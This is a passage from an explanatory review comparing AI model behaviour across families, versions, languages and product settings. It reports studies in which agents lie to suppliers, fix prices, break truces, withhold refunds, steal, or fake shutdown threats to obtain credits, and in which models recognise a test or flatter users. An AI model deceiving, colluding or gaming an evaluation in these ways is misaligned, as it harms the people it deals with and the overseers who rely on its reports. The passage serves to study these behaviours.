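| GPT-5.5 | None found | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No lies to suppliers | Proposed a price floor, then undercut it |
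| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | No |
| Grok 4.7 | Yes | No |

Lying to suppliers no longer looks like a difference between Claude and GPT, as it did until September 2026. Andon Labs had used GPT models as its example of success without misconduct, and it never caught GPT-6 Astra lying. But GPT-6 Sol, from the same generation, lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Claude's record on price-fixing improved between versions. Opus 5 fixed prices in every Arena game, while Opus 5.5 considered it about thirty times and always declined. The two played against different rivals, but Opus 5.5's recorded refusals show that it did not merely lack a willing partner.

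A single incident can give the wrong impression of which model breaks agreements most often. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Across all the runs, however, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

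The same model can also look honest in one test and dishonest in another. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, notes that Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Both findings can be right, because models in Vending-Bench are told that only money counts, and few conversations in an ordinary safety audit are likely to reward a lie so directly.

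Small numbers of runs make the rates uncertain. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, in other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models had the same underlying tendency, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but it tried to coordinate more than twice as often per email as well.

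### Clean conduct, poor skill and suspicion

An agent may behave well because it isn't skilled enough at its task to cheat. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did not tell the lies that earlier Claude models told, but did much worse at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 and accepted prices about twice as high. A model that hardly bargains has little occasion to invent a rival's quote, so its honesty may partly reflect weak negotiation. When Opus 4.8 did turn down an unethical plan, it usually cited the risk of punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics.

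Opus 4.8 also looked disorganized. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept overlapping notes with names such as "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". Part of its trouble came from Andon Labs running it at "Max" reasoning effort, which used about five times as many reasoning tokens as "High". The extra text filled the model's memory, so the harness had to condense the record more than twice as often. The model did much better with less reasoning, probably because it kept more of its history in view. Fable 5, by contrast, scored about the same at every setting, so running all models at maximum effort would not be a fair comparison.

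An agent's results can depend on which company's API serves the model. Aigazine reports that Andon Labs first tested the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking through another company's API, then tested the same model under the same rules through the API of the model's developer. The second run ended with clearly more money and made Kimi the best open model on the benchmark.

Some models also work out that the business isn't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying refunds because the customers were part of a simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that its successor, Fable 5.2, recalled details from the published paper about the benchmark. Fable 5.2 suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps, placed only small orders, missed wholesale prices and finished 12th. It might have ordered more boldly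 if it had never read the paper, so its small orders aren't clear evidence of a timid character. Models can suspect a simulation even when the setting is real. In the AI Village, where the internet and the recipients of emails were real, Gemini 3 Pro referred to the last day of 2025 "in this simulation".

### Businesses with real money

Real businesses avoid this problem but are harder to compare. In Project Vend, Claude ran a real shop in Anthropic's office. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) explains that the shop did better in its second phase, after getting a newer model, new instructions, more tools and new roles all at once, so nobody can tell how much the model contributed. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines in the offices of different companies, where both the agents and the customers differed.

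A newer experiment gives three models the same conditions. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses of their own devising. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, explains that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and no human help. All 15 lost money:

| Model | Sales, five businesses | Average loss | Range of losses |
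|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18–$254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95–$503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130–$311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first because it spent little. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three. The ranking therefore reflects caution as much as skill. The 77-hour run was also a short time for a new business to find customers. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales, and half of its losses came from one business, which printed funeral programs. Fable 5.2 was timid as a simulated shopkeeper in November but spent more freely than Astra here, with real money at stake.

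### Five simulated towns

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, placed ten agents in a simulated town and counted what they did over 15 days. They built five such towns with the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Each town had more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. Agents could talk, trade, write laws and vote. They could also steal, punch one another and burn down buildings, though the rules forbade all three. According to Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the town had no overall goal, but agents had to earn energy to survive.

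The crime totals below come from alphai.cz (2026), which read them from Emergence AI's graph. The deceptions are lies that the researchers confirmed against the town's records.

| Town | Survivors | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |

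The total for the mixed town is uncertain, because Akkil and colleagues count 237 crimes there in their paper.

Grok's town became notorious because everyone in it was dead within four days. Its agents committed 183 crimes in that time, or about 46 a day. Gemini's agents committed crimes at about the same rate, with 683 in 15 days, and all survived, so crime alone can't explain the collapse of Grok's town.

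The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful, but they died. Agents in this world die when they run out of energy or when the others vote to remove them. The GPT-5-mini agents never voted, so they must have run out of energy. heise's *Research simulation* also implies that they didn't eat. Their low crime count may be due more to how little they managed to do than to good character. GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash are small models, while Claude Sonnet is in the middle of Anthropic's range. Akkil and colleagues describe the four as matched by cost and warn against treating the results as a ranking.

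Claude's agents broke none of the explicit rules but told the most confirmed lies, 18 in total. Typically, an agent announced that it had no credits left and would shut down unless others sent some, but the ledger showed that it still had credits. The count excludes 11 other flagged messages from what the agents declared to be experiments. Claude's town ran almost four times as long as Grok's, so their daily rates of confirmed lies were similar, at 1.2 and 1.0. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged the suspicious messages, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have judged the Gemini town differently. In the mixed town, the researchers could confirm only 12 of the 28 flagged messages as lies, and some of the others were true reports of thefts and fires.

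The agents in Claude's government cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and approved 98% of the time. Akkil and colleagues call this government "deliberative", which is generous, since approval above 85% suggests a rubber stamp on their own scale. The AI Village agents similarly tended to encourage one another's mistakes.

The mixed town tests whether a model keeps its character in other company. These are crimes as a share of all actions:

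| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Grok agents' crime rate fell by about 90% in the mixed town, where they committed 10 crimes rather than the roughly 105 expected at their earlier rate. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of a law-abiding majority, though elsewhere they describe the same town as having a "high-violation majority". Some other feature of the Grok town, such as agents retaliating against one another, could explain the difference equally well. The researchers also suggest that other agents' influence led Claude agents to commit crimes, but they base this on three crimes in 8,168 actions.

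Lying also changed with the mix of models in a town. Gemini agents told 10 of the 12 confirmed lies in the mixed town and Claude agents told none, although Claude agents lied more than Gemini agents when each had their own town. However, the mixed town had only two Claude agents, and the researchers report a single representative run of each town. They ran each setup several times and found the same broad pattern, but the exact numbers varied.

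Agents running on the same model also behaved very differently from one another. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of its 237 crimes, at rates of 7.8% and 3.1% of their actions. The third, Anchor, committed three crimes, a rate of 0.6%, close to the rates for Grok and GPT-5-mini. The agents had different roles and met different neighbors, so a town with Anchor as its only Gemini agent would have made the model family look peaceful.

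## Changes across versions of one family

The three Gemini agents in the mixed town behaved very differently even though they ran the same version, and each new release adds more variation. Drift is a change in a family's traits from one version to the next, or in one product over time. If a family drifts a lot, it may no longer have a trait that researchers measured last year.

### Fixed prompts and real conversations

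Researchers track drift by sending the same prompts to successive versions or by sampling people's real conversations with each one.

Fixed prompts rule out differences in what users asked. But the results still depend on the scoring and the interface settings, and a trait can change unnoticed if none of the prompts bring it out. The prompts also become outdated. Findeis and colleagues use prompts that people typed in mid-2024, and people may ask for quite different things now.

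Real conversations cover current use, including topics that nobody would have thought to test, but each version has different users. If lawyers move to a new version and teenagers stay with the old one, the new version will look more formal even if both would have answered each person the same way. Researchers can adjust for the topic and the task, but not for things they didn't record. Usually only the developer has the conversations, so outsiders can't check the result.

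With either method, researchers need to know how much an unchanged model would seem to change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends a null test, in which researchers sample the same model twice and compare the two samples. The difference should be close to zero, and any difference is noise. Researchers can then report their study's resolution, the smallest change it can reliably detect. Kaplan found that no earlier study of drift in deployed models had reported one.

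Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

Test settings can also hide drift. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. When the model reasoned before answering, its behavior looked normal even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful, and the change showed only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, its behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. The model was small and the harmful training was deliberate, but the result shows how a test with reasoning switched on could miss a change that people using the model without reasoning would notice.

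### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that ran as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Code that ran after removing other text | 52% | 70% |
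| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argues that many readers confused capability with behavior when they concluded that GPT-4 had got worse. In the clearest example, the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted that as a failure even when the code was right. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, GPT-4's score rose between March and June instead of falling.

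Formatting could also make the June version look better. In a program that answered questions by searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. The March score was low partly because GPT-4 didn't put its answers in the format the program required, so the program rejected even correct ones.

The critics also objected to the prime-number test because the first version of the paper tested only primes. They tried 500 composite numbers, which aren't prime, and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "composite". The revised paper uses 500 of each, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The June version scored 51.1%, close to that level, but the March version scored 84.0%, which is too high for a model that always gives the same answer. The March version probably did better on the revised test than on the critics'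 test because the revised test includes easy composites such as 16,450, while the critics had excluded composites with small factors.

Most of the remaining drop occurred because the June version stopped following the prompt's instruction to think step by step. Its answers averaged four characters, compared with 638 for the March version. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so the gap was about three quarters smaller than the original 33 points. For a study of personality, the shorter answers and the refusals to give opinions are more interesting than the change in scores.

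Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 kept answering the opinion questions, but 27% of its answers changed between the March and June versions. When they asked the same version twice, only 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed, so randomness explains only a small part of the shift.

### Claude, GPT and Gemini over about a year

Findeis and colleagues applied fixed prompts to three families. The table lists each family's scores relative to GPT-4o, from oldest version to newest. The Claude versions are Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7. The GPT versions are GPT-5-Chat, GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat, and the Gemini versions are 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

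| Trait | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical considerations | −0.04, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01 | −0.02, −0.06, −0.04 | 0.11, 0.06, 0.09 |
| Bold and italic type | −0.42, 0.11, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.69, −0.50, −0.43 | 0.71, 0.65, 0.68 |
| Compliments the user's question | −0.07, −0.02, −0.05, −0.01 | 0.20, −0.10, 0.00 | 0.55, −0.03, 0.03 |
| Friendlier tone | −0.17, −0.02, −0.09, −0.01 | 0.26, −0.18, 0.14 | 0.48, −0.10, 0.04 |

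The families stayed similar on ethical considerations and continued to differ in their use of bold and italic type. They converged on compliments, where the gap between the highest and lowest family shrank from 0.62 among the oldest versions to 0.04 among the newest. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge instead of Gemini, the gap still shrank, but by less, from 0.57 to 0.16.

To measure stability, Findeis and colleagues took the largest difference between any two versions of a family on each trait, then averaged these differences over all 40 traits. The result was 0.26 for GPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini. GPT's personality was the least stable, even though its three versions were released closer together than the other families' versions.

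Part of GPT's figure comes from counting one change several times. Its four largest changes were in bold type, length, structured formatting and conciseness, which mostly reflect a switch to short, plain answers. Without those four traits, GPT is still the least stable, but by a smaller margin, with an average of about 0.17 compared with 0.12 for Gemini and 0.10 for Claude. GPT is also the least stable with the Claude judge, which gives averages over all 40 traits of 0.44 for GPT, 0.21 for Claude and 0.14 for Gemini.

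Most of GPT's change came in one step, between GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.1-Chat. Gemini kept its long, formatted answers but became much less friendly and complimentary after 2.5 Pro, and its politeness score fell from 0.47 to −0.18. Claude changed more gradually, adding formatting with each version. It also began to end on a question more often, mainly with Opus 4.7 (from 0.06 to 0.23), which was from a different product line as well as being newer.

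*Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compares whole responses instead of a list of traits. It covers 32 models from six families on 10,000 prompts and converts each response into coordinates, so that similar texts lie close together. Models from the same family clustered together, but the distances between families shrank over time. This measure mixes style with content, so some of the convergence may mean that newer models more often give the same correct answer.

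### Claude in real conversations

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* compared Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 using 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which the user had set a subjective task, such as asking for advice on a job offer. Anthropic sampled equally across the three models and 20 languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination. The conversations took place over two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

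The researchers started with the 3,307 values from *Values in the Wild* (2025), which Zhang and colleagues also used. They grouped similar values by hand, which left 339. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read each conversation and marked every value as present or absent in Claude's responses. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so the researchers could control for them.

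A statistical method then looked for values that tended to appear together. Responses with "encouragement" often also had "positive framing", for example, and less often had "accuracy". The method placed such groups at opposite ends of an axis, and a conversation's position depends on which end's values Claude expressed more. There were four axes:

- Deference or caution: accommodating the user's wishes, or guarding against harm.
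- Warmth or rigor: encouragement, or accuracy.
- Depth or brevity: explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked.
- Candor or execution: admitting uncertainty, or giving a polished, confident result.

Anthropic reports each version's average position in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations:

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | 0.14 deference | 0.09 deference | 0.24 caution |
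| Warmth or rigor | 0.17 warmth | 0.10 rigor | 0.07 rigor |
| Depth or brevity | 0.14 brevity | 0.08 brevity | 0.23 depth |

The 0.07 is calculated from the other two figures in its row, since three equally sized samples must average to zero. That figure conflicts with Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.7 leans furthest towards rigor. On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leaned towards candor and Opus 4.6 towards execution.

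These differences are small. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are 0.33 standard deviations apart on caution. If positions follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Opus 4.6 one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the versions were identical. A user might not notice the difference in one conversation but could over many. Opus 4.7 more often warned of risks unprompted and criticized users' work, while Sonnet 4.6 more often joked, comforted and affirmed.

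The study also helps separate differences between versions from differences between product lines. On caution and depth, Opus 4.7 differs from Opus 4.6 by more than 0.3, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 are only about 0.05 apart. On warmth, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 differ by 0.27, while the two Opus versions hardly differ. A researcher who compared only Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.7 would have attributed both differences to the newer release. This comparison covers only three models, so the pattern may not apply to other Claude versions.

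The four axes capture only 15% of the variation left after the controls, so a version could change a good deal without moving on any of them. The controls may also miss some differences between users, such as the kind of person who picks Opus over Sonnet. And the ends of two axes are not strict opposites, since, according to The Decoder, the same conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candor and execution.

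Anthropic was studying its own models, and one of the three supplied the labels. The researchers checked the method by hand and on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but labels from a model in another family would be a stronger check. Anthropic notes that the profiles match the impressions of users and its own staff, including complaints that Opus 4.7 hedges. As The Decoder observes, a match with Anthropic's own descriptions is not independent evidence. Outsiders can't repeat the study without the conversations, and the study can't show how Claude compares with GPT or Gemini.

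Anthropic suggests running such profiles before and after each release to flag unexpected shifts. Two changes in OpenAI's models illustrate the kind of shift this would catch.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

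Fixed prompts could have caught the change only if someone had run them on the right product at the right time. A monthly test of ChatGPT would have had about a one-in-ten chance of falling within those three days. Testers could not have detected the change from the name GPT-4o, because ChatGPT's model had already had five major updates under that name (Willison, 2025).

The choice of prompts would have mattered too. The *Feedback Forensics* score for compliments would probably have risen, since it easily detected the flattery of the experimental Llama 4 Maverick. But its everyday prompts seldom lead a model to endorse something dangerous, so detecting that behavior takes prompts written for the purpose. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating the symptoms, which it supplied.

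OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, but told its testers to focus on tone and style and didn't explicitly mention flattery. techyes.pages.dev's *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* reports that some expert testers found the model "slightly off", while offline tests and user trials had positive results. OpenAI had also begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

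OpenAI therefore had real conversations available, but it was measuring whether people liked the responses, and people often like flattery. Labeling what the responses contained, as Anthropic did, would have been more useful. If the labeling had run continuously, a shift towards deference and warmth might have shown up within a day or two. A study that collects conversations for two weeks and publishes weeks later would have been far too slow.

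### Goblins in GPT-5.1 and later versions

The second change was slower and much less serious. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this alarming, but mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4.

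OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned them about 78 times as often as other responses did. While training the models for this personality, OpenAI had used a reward signal meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them.

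The habit then spread to responses outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when the instructions were absent. Some of the models' own answers then became training examples for later models, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. It mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting.

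A fixed list of traits would almost certainly have missed this. None of the 40 traits in *Feedback Forensics* concerns goblins, and 500 prompts are too few to detect a change in how often a rare word appears. Suppose, for example, that "goblin" appeared in one response in 2,000 before the change. A 175% rise would take the expected number of mentions in 500 responses from 0.25 to 0.69, so most tests would find none or one. Anthropic's value axes would probably have missed it too, because a response can use a goblin metaphor while expressing almost any value.

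Counting words in real conversations revealed the change only because a safety researcher had noticed the creatures and asked for those words to be included. A program that compared the frequency of every word between two versions could have found them without anyone noticing them first, though someone would still have to read the examples. OpenAI's search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used as verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

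### When a difference belongs to the family

An invented example shows how drift can make a comparison of families misleading. Two families each release three versions, and researchers score them for warmth from 0 to 100:

| Family (invented) | First version | Second version | Third version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 | 74 | 72 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 |

Family A is 12 points warmer than family B on average, but B's newest version is 6 points warmer than A's. The average is misleading because B's versions differ by 40 points, far more than the gap between the families. When every version of A is compared with every version of B, A is warmer in six of the nine pairs. The average is a poor guide for someone choosing a model today, but one version is also too little evidence to call B the warmer family.

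A difference should therefore count as family-level only if it holds in most pairings of versions and also between the newest ones. The gap between the newest versions should be larger than the change that repeating the test or using a different judge could produce. If one family is changing steadily, as B is, the trend is more informative than an average.

The finding that Gemini uses more bold and italic type than Claude passes this test. Every Gemini version scored higher than every Claude version with both judges, and the newest versions of each differed by 0.34 with the Gemini judge and 0.17 with the Claude judge. However, Claude's use has been rising toward Gemini's, so the difference may not last.

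Friendliness is closer to the invented example. Gemini's average score is 0.14 and Claude's is −0.07, but nearly all of that gap comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced twice. The newest versions differ by only 0.05, and their order reverses with the Claude judge.

With only three or four versions per family, differences between families can also arise by chance. If three Gemini and four Claude versions were drawn from the same distribution, all three Gemini versions would score above or below all four Claude versions in 2 of the 35 possible arrangements, or about 6% of the time. Across 40 unrelated traits, about two would separate the families completely by chance.

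On more than a dozen of the 40 traits, the Gemini judge's scores for Gemini models don't overlap with its scores for Claude models. That is far more than chance would be expected to produce, even though several of those traits are correlated. The scores for GPT and Claude models overlap on every trait, mainly because GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.1-Chat score so far apart.

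## How language, prompts and product settings change the results

A model family's position relative to other families could stay the same in every comparison of successive versions but change when someone writes in another language, uses the app or increases the reasoning setting.

### Two models that swap places

In 2026, researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China published a study in *Royal Society Open Science* that tests this for language. They gave a Big Five questionnaire with 60 statements to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Baidu's Ernie 3.5 and Mistral's Le Chat. Each model answered 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin Chinese, and Le Chat also answered in French. PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* gives two models' averages for openness, on a scale from 1 to 5:

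| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.74 | 4.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.38 | 4.81 |

GPT-4o is the more open model by 0.36 points in English, and DeepSeek-V3 is the more open by 0.78 in Chinese.

Random variation is very unlikely to explain the reversal. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-4o took a Big Five test 20 times and averaged 4.68 for openness, close to the English figure above, with a standard deviation of 0.25 between runs. With that much variation, an average of 30 runs has a standard error of about 0.05 (0.25/√30), far smaller than the 0.71 drop in GPT-4o's score.

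The effect of language differed between models. According to RedUSERS's *Los idiomas cambian la personalidad de los chatbots* (2026), ChatGPT and Le Chat described themselves as more agreeable, conscientious and open in English than in Chinese. The two Chinese models scored higher on trust and intellectual curiosity in Chinese. But Gemini was more conscientious and less negative in Chinese, so the models didn't all look best in their developer's main language. The models also didn't resemble people in their developers' countries, and the Chinese models were especially unlike Chinese respondents.

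*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which Chinese prompts drew more relationship-focused answers and English prompts more individualistic ones. *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026) mentions that Claude's tone is warmer in Arabic. Language effects like these change how models rank against each other only if they differ from model to model.

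*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) provides the best evidence that language matters little. Ten models answered a values questionnaire in English and Chinese, and each model's two sets of scores correlated at 0.954 or higher. But a correlation within one model can't detect a shift that affects all its scores equally. For example, if model A scores 5, 4 and 2 on three values in English, and 4.6, 3.6 and 1.6 in Chinese, the correlation is 1. If model B scores 4.8, 3.8 and 1.8 in both languages, A scores higher than B on every value in English and lower on every value in Chinese.

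*Clash of Languages* (2026) measures how politically neutral models' answers are in different languages. On all 14 topics, neutrality scores varied more between languages than between models.

### Question order, wording and earlier answers

Tosato and colleagues studied smaller changes with a framework called PERSIST. They gave the Big Five Inventory and a test of manipulative, narcissistic and callous traits to open models with 1 billion to more than 400 billion parameters. The models answered the questions one at a time in 250 random orders, with their earlier answers still in the conversation. The researchers also prepared 100 rewordings of each question and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0.

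Their main measure was how much a model's answer to the same question varied between runs. Larger models varied less, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Two of the effects depended on size:

| Change | 19 models under 50 billion parameters | 4 models of 50 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording questions, compared with only reordering them | No significant effect | Answers varied more |
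| Keeping earlier answers in the conversation | Answers varied much more | Answers varied less |

The column for large models covers two Llama and two Qwen models. Tosato and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the effect of earlier answers in this group, but their test can't give a value below 0.06 with only four models. The test must have counted individual questions rather than models, so the result is strong evidence about these four models but only weak evidence about large models in general.

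The researchers also rewrote the statements to suit an AI, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before, so asking a program about human feelings isn't the only cause of the instability.

Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behavior. That goes beyond their data, which are self-reports. The standard deviation of 0.3 is for a single question, while a Big Five trait score averages about nine questions. If the errors are independent, the trait score has a standard deviation of 0.3/√9 = 0.1. If an early answer pushes all the later ones in the same direction, it could stay near 0.3. Question order alone could therefore produce a gap of 0.2 between two models that each took the test once, but an average over 250 orders is far more precise.

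Models also differ in how much the wording of instructions affects them. Shao and colleagues gave their nine models a second set of instructions with the same meaning. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed their ratings relatively little, while other models changed more, sometimes mainly in one language. The two sets of answers date from different periods, so unannounced model updates may have contributed to the changes.

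Decision tasks may be less sensitive to changes in the prompt than questionnaires. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% of their average across five versions of the prompt, while results on three decision tasks varied by only 1.7–2.5%.

### System prompts and apps

An explicit instruction about personality can have a large effect. When Fitz and colleagues told models to be high or low in conscientiousness, scores on most safety benchmarks changed by more than one standard deviation. The effect held across different wordings and temperatures. However, that standard deviation measures variation between prompts and runs, so if repeated runs differ by only one percentage point, a two-point change counts as two standard deviations.

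The system prompts in consumer apps are rarely so blunt, and copying one into the API doesn't recreate the app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tested this with approximations of the apps' system prompts. Repeated answers to the same question agreed 97.2% of the time in the plain API, 95.4% with the system prompt and 94.8% in the app. But adding the prompt barely changed the average accuracy gap between app and API, from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points, so something else must cause most of that gap. No published study appears to have run the same check on tone.

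The app and the API give noticeably different text. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) scored how similar answers were in meaning, with 1 being identical. The average was 0.802 among repeated API answers, 0.863 among repeated app answers, and 0.626 between API and app answers. The API sometimes returned only the chosen option of a multiple-choice question, while the app almost always added an explanation. A study of answer length would therefore rate the same model as terse through the API and talkative in the app.

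Whether a model shows worse traits through the API or in the app depends on the model and the measure. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* compares seven models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, and finds less self-reported hostility through the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) scores chatbots' behavior in long conversations. It found that ChatGPT-4o's harmful behavior was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the app, where the model suggested seeking help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app than through the API. It was better than ChatGPT-4o in both, but the gap between them was much narrower in the app.

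Grok is the most extreme case. In February 2026, researchers asked Grok 4.1 Fast to rate the ethnonationalist claim in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* from 0 to 100. The API scores averaged 75. On the web, 13 of 15 runs gave 0 and the other two gave 40 and 42. In one web run, Grok answered 40 and then added a 0, so some zeros may be malfunctions rather than judgments. Gemini 3 scored higher on the web than through its API, so no simple correction would convert API scores into web scores.

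### Temperature and reasoning effort

A model gives each possible next token i a score z_i. The temperature T then sets the probability of choosing it:

p_i ∝ exp(z_i / T)

Suppose a model rates a statement 4 with 80% probability and 5 with 20% at a temperature of 1. The odds are 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares them, to 16 to 1, and doubling it takes their square root, 2 to 1:

| Temperature | Chance of a 4 | Chance of a 5 | Average rating |
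|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 4.06 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4.20 |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 4.33 |

Temperature can change a model's average score as well as the spread of its scores, but mostly when no answer is much more likely than the others. A model that chooses 4 with 99.9% probability at a temperature of 1 would still choose it 97% of the time at a temperature of 2.

Setting every model to the same temperature doesn't make them equally random. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found this with word associations rather than personality traits. A Qwen model's responses varied very little even at a temperature of 2, while smaller models' responses varied more.

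Changing the temperature or reasoning effort seems to have little effect on average trait scores. In *Effects of personality steering*, these changes altered the spread of Big Five scores but left the averages largely unchanged. That study covered only GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, however, and extraversion and neuroticism have shifted with temperature in some other models.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the effect of wording. In *Clash of Languages*, each combination of model, language and topic had ten different prompts. Differences within these groups made up 87.3% of the variation in neutrality scores at a temperature of 0.7 and 86.8% at 0. The prompts' average effect across models explained at most 45% of the variation within groups, so models may react differently to the same wording.

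Tosato and colleagues found that answers varied more with reasoning switched on in Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models, and varied more as reasoning effort rose in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. They suggest that a model arrives at a different justification in each run and answers accordingly. Reasoning can also change the average answer. It lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's average rating of the ethnonationalist claim by 24 points. No study appears to have tested whether reasoning or the temperature setting makes some model families warmer or more polite than others.

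### Memory and long conversations

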